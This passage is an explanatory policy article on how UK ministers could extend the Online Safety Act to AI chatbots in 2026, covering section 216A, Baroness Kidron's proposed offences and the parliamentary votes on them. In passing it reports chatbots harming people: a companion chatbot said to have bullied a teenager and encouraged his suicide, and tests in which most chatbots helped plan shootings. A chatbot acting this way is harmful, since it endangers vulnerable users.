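Ministers could also narrow the children's measures without dropping them. DSIT exempted chatbots typically used in business or customer service, and left the detailed definitions to regulations "in due course". Ministers could arguably comply with the text while interpreting "primary purpose" strictly, or while requiring only a five-minute break after several hours of use.

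Burnham closed DSIT within weeks of the progress statement. The government's website now labels the March consultation paper, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), as the work of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". This label does not cancel any of the promises. Kendall signed the forewords to both the June and July documents, but Nandy now has to decide how much of their chatbot policy to carry out.

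## The power to extend the Act and the votes on it

Section 216A allows a minister to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots it doesn't cover, but doesn't require it. Parliament created the power in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. Baroness Kidron, a peer who belongs to no party and founded the children's organisation 5Rights Foundation, thought the power too weak and proposed making it a crime to supply an unsafe chatbot. The House of Lords voted for her proposal in March, the Commons rejected it in April, and two days later the Lords accepted that decision by six votes.

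### What the power covers

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets out the power. It applies to any "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate content with AI, even if only part of the service can. This includes standalone chatbots, companion apps, image generators and shop websites with an automated assistant.

The Secretary of State may amend any provision of the Online Safety Act, but only to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from two things:

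- illegal content that AI generates
- the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences

The second could apply even when a chatbot's answer is legal in itself. For example, someone planning an attack might ask when a building is busiest, and the answer would be harmless in a guidebook.

Ministers could give AI companies the same illegal content duties as social networks and search engines, or similar ones, and the linked duties to let users report content and to run a complaints procedure. They could also make AI companies report child sexual abuse material and act against fraudulent advertisements. One existing duty covers only priority illegal content on other services, but ministers could make it stricter for AI companies by applying it to all illegal AI content.

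Ofcom could receive matching powers to demand information from AI companies, fine them, charge them fees and write codes of practice for them. Companies based abroad could have the same duties if they had the UK links that the Act already requires of other services.

The regulations could also change the Act's definitions, including its provisions on content from bots. A minister could use this power to specify whose intention counts when a chatbot writes something that would be a crime only if a person meant it. The minister could also take AI services out of an existing category, such as search services, as long as the purpose was to reduce harm. The Act's definition of harm is the only provision the minister may not change.

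Ministers can exempt particular kinds of AI service, or set thresholds that a service must meet before it has any duties. This could spare a shop with an automated assistant, but a threshold based on the number of users could also spare a small companion app that was much more dangerous.

Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament can reject draft regulations but not amend them, so an MP who disliked one exemption would have to accept it or vote against the whole set.

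### An option with conditions attached

The government tabled the power on 2 March 2026, two weeks after Starmer promised to force every chatbot provider to accept the illegal content duties. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which explained the power to Parliament, was much more cautious than Starmer's promise. It called the power "discretionary" and said ministers would consult first and then use it only "if the evidence supports" doing so.

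The government said it could not write detailed duties into the Bill because it did not yet know which measures would work. That is a fair argument for leaving the details until later, but it doesn't explain why the government left open whether there would be any duties at all. Under section 216A, a minister could also make regulations without consulting anyone, or hold a consultation and then do nothing.

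The memorandum also said that exemptions and thresholds would keep the rules "targeted and proportionate". This is sensible but hard to reconcile with a promise about all providers.

The same day, two ministers, Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt, told the Conservative frontbencher Lord Davies that work with Ofcom had shown the Act to have an "uneven application" to generative AI (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, then defended the power in the Lords.

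### Kidron's alternative

Kidron proposed a group of criminal offences. As the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones summarised it in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), her package would create strict offences for supplying chatbots that produce harmful material, outlaw coercive design and make senior technology executives personally liable.

According to Hansard, one of the offences, in amendment 422D, would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or real-world violence, threatens national security or encourages activity that threatens public safety. It would also have been a crime to supply a chatbot without assessing these risks, or to release one without acting on the risks found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

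The first part was very strict because prosecutors would not have had to prove that a company intended or even knew about the output. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might still have committed the offence if one user manipulated the chatbot into generating text that praised an attack. The parts about assessing and acting on risks are easier to defend, since they would have punished companies for failing to check.

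To show that the danger was real, Kidron cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings in the United States, including at a school and a synagogue. She also told peers about Megan Garcia, who had come to Parliament that month to speak about her son, Sewell Setzer. Kidron said a companion chatbot had coerced and bullied him and eventually encouraged him to kill himself.

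### Her objections and the government's replies

Kidron complained that the power was "limitless in wording but uncertain in application". Officials had told her that they meant to narrow the definition later, and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. In Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Debates between Lord Hanson of Flint and Baroness Kidron* (2026), she said officials had described the government's policy as "chatbots only".

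Six weeks later the policing minister, Sarah Jones, argued almost the opposite. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), she told the Commons that the government's approach was broader than Kidron's because it would also cover image generators and chatbot toys. She was right that section 216A can reach image generators, though regulations may not. Her point about toys is weaker, since amendment 422D defined a chatbot as a system that imitates human conversation, which a talking toy does.

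Kidron also objected that the power covered only illegal content, not chatbots that manipulate children by lawful means. An MP made a similar point in the Commons, comparing the government's approach to waiting for an aircraft to crash before considering its safety features. Regulations can cover the design of an AI service as well as the removal of content, but only where the design relates to illegal content or priority offences. The MP's comparison was therefore somewhat unfair, but Kidron's basic objection stands.

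On enforcement, she said that the government was adding duties to a system already slow and ineffective. Hanson replied that Ofcom had considerable powers and could use them against companies abroad, whereas the offences she proposed "would not apply overseas". He also argued that these offences would create legal uncertainty and catch people acting in good faith.

Hanson's point about foreign companies matters because many of the best-known chatbots are American. But the same Bill contained ministers' own offences for abuse-image generators and nudification tools, so they did not oppose criminal law in general. The makers of those tools are easier to blame, though, than the maker of a general chatbot that produces harmful content.

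Kidron's worry about enforcement has since gained some support. On 3 November, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Those duties are different from the illegal content duties, but Ofcom enforces both.

Her last objection was that a parent whose child is in danger has nobody to turn to, because Ofcom has no duty to take up an individual complaint and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person. Regulations under section 216A could require companies to run complaints procedures, which would help a little, but the parent would still be complaining to the company that made the chatbot. Hanson did not answer this objection in his speeches of 16 April.

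### How Parliament voted

A Bill becomes law only when both Houses agree on its text, so they send amendments back and forth until one side gives way. The Lords voted on chatbots four times:

| Date (2026) | House | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Lords | Kidron's duty to assess the risk of generating child abuse images | 121 | 145 |
| 18 March | Lords | Kidron's amendment 422D | 203 | 148 |
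| 18 March | Lords | The government's power | 83 | 64 |
| 14 April | Commons | Rejecting Kidron's offences | No recorded vote | No recorded vote |
| 14 April | Commons | Accepting the power, together with hundreds of other amendments | 247 | 21 |
| 16 April | Lords | Kidron's motion to insist on her offences | 115 | 121 |

Kidron's first proposal, amendment 209, was more modest than the offences. According to UK Parliament's list of amendments, it would have required online services, including those that offer large language models, to assess how likely someone was to use them to create child sexual abuse images. A company already covered by the Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days. Hanson said this would duplicate existing rules, and asked her to wait for the government's own amendment, which he had tabled that day. Kidron had seen the government's amendment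 only an hour before everyone else. She offered to back down if anyone could tell her that it would do the same thing as hers, but nobody could. Most Conservatives stayed away from the vote, and UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) lists only 11 on her side.

On 18 March, 79 Conservatives voted with her, according to UK Parliament, in what she believed was a free vote for their party. The recorded vote was on amendment 422D, but *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, a note by the law firm RPC, reports that the Lords approved the set of amendments. Three Labour peers also voted against the government. One of them, Lord Stevenson, had welcomed the power but said it did not go far enough, according to Parallel Parliament.

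The Lords approved the government's power later the same day, so it had now approved both plans. Fewer than half as many peers voted this time. All the supporters were Labour except two peers without a party, and UK Parliament lists Kidron among those who voted against.

On 14 April, the Commons removed the offences she had proposed without a recorded vote. The government instead offered to report to Parliament on its progress by the end of the year. Chi Onwurah asked Jones to commit to action on chatbots in the same period, but Jones promised only to work with DSIT to do what they could "as quickly as we can". MPs accepted the power in the same vote as disputed changes to protest law, so the 21 votes against are weak evidence of opinion on chatbots.

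When the Bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, Kidron called the report "process not action", according to Hansard. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* records that Hanson also promised to show draft regulations to the relevant committees, opposition spokespeople and Kidron before formally presenting them. Kidron pressed her motion anyway and narrowly lost. UK Parliament lists 46 Conservatives voting with her, down from 79 in March. That fall of 33 was much larger than the margin of her defeat.

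### The offence that did not become law

Some lawyers have wrongly described Kidron's offences as part of the final Crime and Policing Act. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* says that the Act makes it an offence to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Wiggin makes the same mistake. Both firms may have relied on the version of the Bill that the Lords approved in March.

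The Act does contain a narrower offence. The UK government explains in a factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), that this offence criminalises AI models "optimised to create" child sexual abuse material. It would not normally apply to the maker of a general-purpose or companion chatbot that produced such material by accident.

The Act also does not place the illegal content duties on every chatbot. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* correctly describes section 216A as a power to expand the law. Ministers have added to the confusion. Jones told MPs in April that the power "means" that chatbots such as Grok "will have to" remove illegal images, but they would have to do so only if ministers made regulations.

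### Three tests for a companion chatbot

Ministers could use section 216A to impose illegal content duties on the maker of a companion app that is a standalone chatbot and gives each user a private character.

If the character produces child sexual abuse material, the power clearly applies. Child sexual abuse offences are priority offences, and ministers could make the company assess the risk, prevent the material and report it. They could also let Ofcom issue the special notices that the Act provides for such content.

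The power probably applies if the character encourages suicide, but the details of the regulations would matter. Encouraging or assisting suicide is a priority offence, and encouraging serious self-harm became one on 8 January 2026 under regulations described in Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. But a person commits these offences only if they intend to encourage the act, so the company could argue that neither it nor the chatbot had that intent. Ministers could prevent this argument by changing the Act's provisions on bots. They would find it harder to cover a character that only agreed with a teenager's despair or advised against telling a parent.

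The power does not apply if the character makes someone emotionally dependent on it, because that is not a crime. The nearest priority offence is controlling or coercive behaviour, but that requires a relationship between two people, and the law does not treat a chatbot as a person.

### The separate power to protect children

Ministers would have to use another law to address dependence on chatbots. Part 3 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 added section 214A to the Online Safety Act. This section lets the Secretary of State require internet companies to keep children off particular services, or away from particular functions, to protect them from a risk of harm. The harm does not have to involve content, illegal or otherwise.

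A minister could therefore use section 214A to bar children from the companion app, or from a feature that makes its character behave like a romantic partner. DSIT's June plan to keep under-18s away from sexualised chatbots fits this power much better than section 216A. But section 214A covers only children's access, so a minister could not use it to protect a lonely adult or to make the company stop its chatbot producing abuse images for adult users.

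The children's power also has a firmer deadline. According to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, ministers must put the first regulations before Parliament within 12 months of publishing a progress statement, which DSIT did on 15 June 2026. If they miss that date, they must explain why and then have six more months. But they could meet the deadline with the social media ban alone and leave chatbots until later.

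### The position in December 2026

Section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act requires ministers to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards using section 216A, unless they present draft regulations before then. In early December, it was unconfirmed whether they had done either.

The duty to report is weak. Ministers must describe their progress, but the law sets no minimum, so they could satisfy the duty by reporting that they had barely started. The law also sets no deadline for the regulations themselves.

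Ian Murray's statement of 16 November concerned Ofcom's codes of practice, which cannot extend the Act to new services. Even if Lisa Nandy presents draft regulations before the end of December, both Houses will have to approve them. Standalone chatbots are therefore unlikely to be subject to any illegal content duties before 2027.
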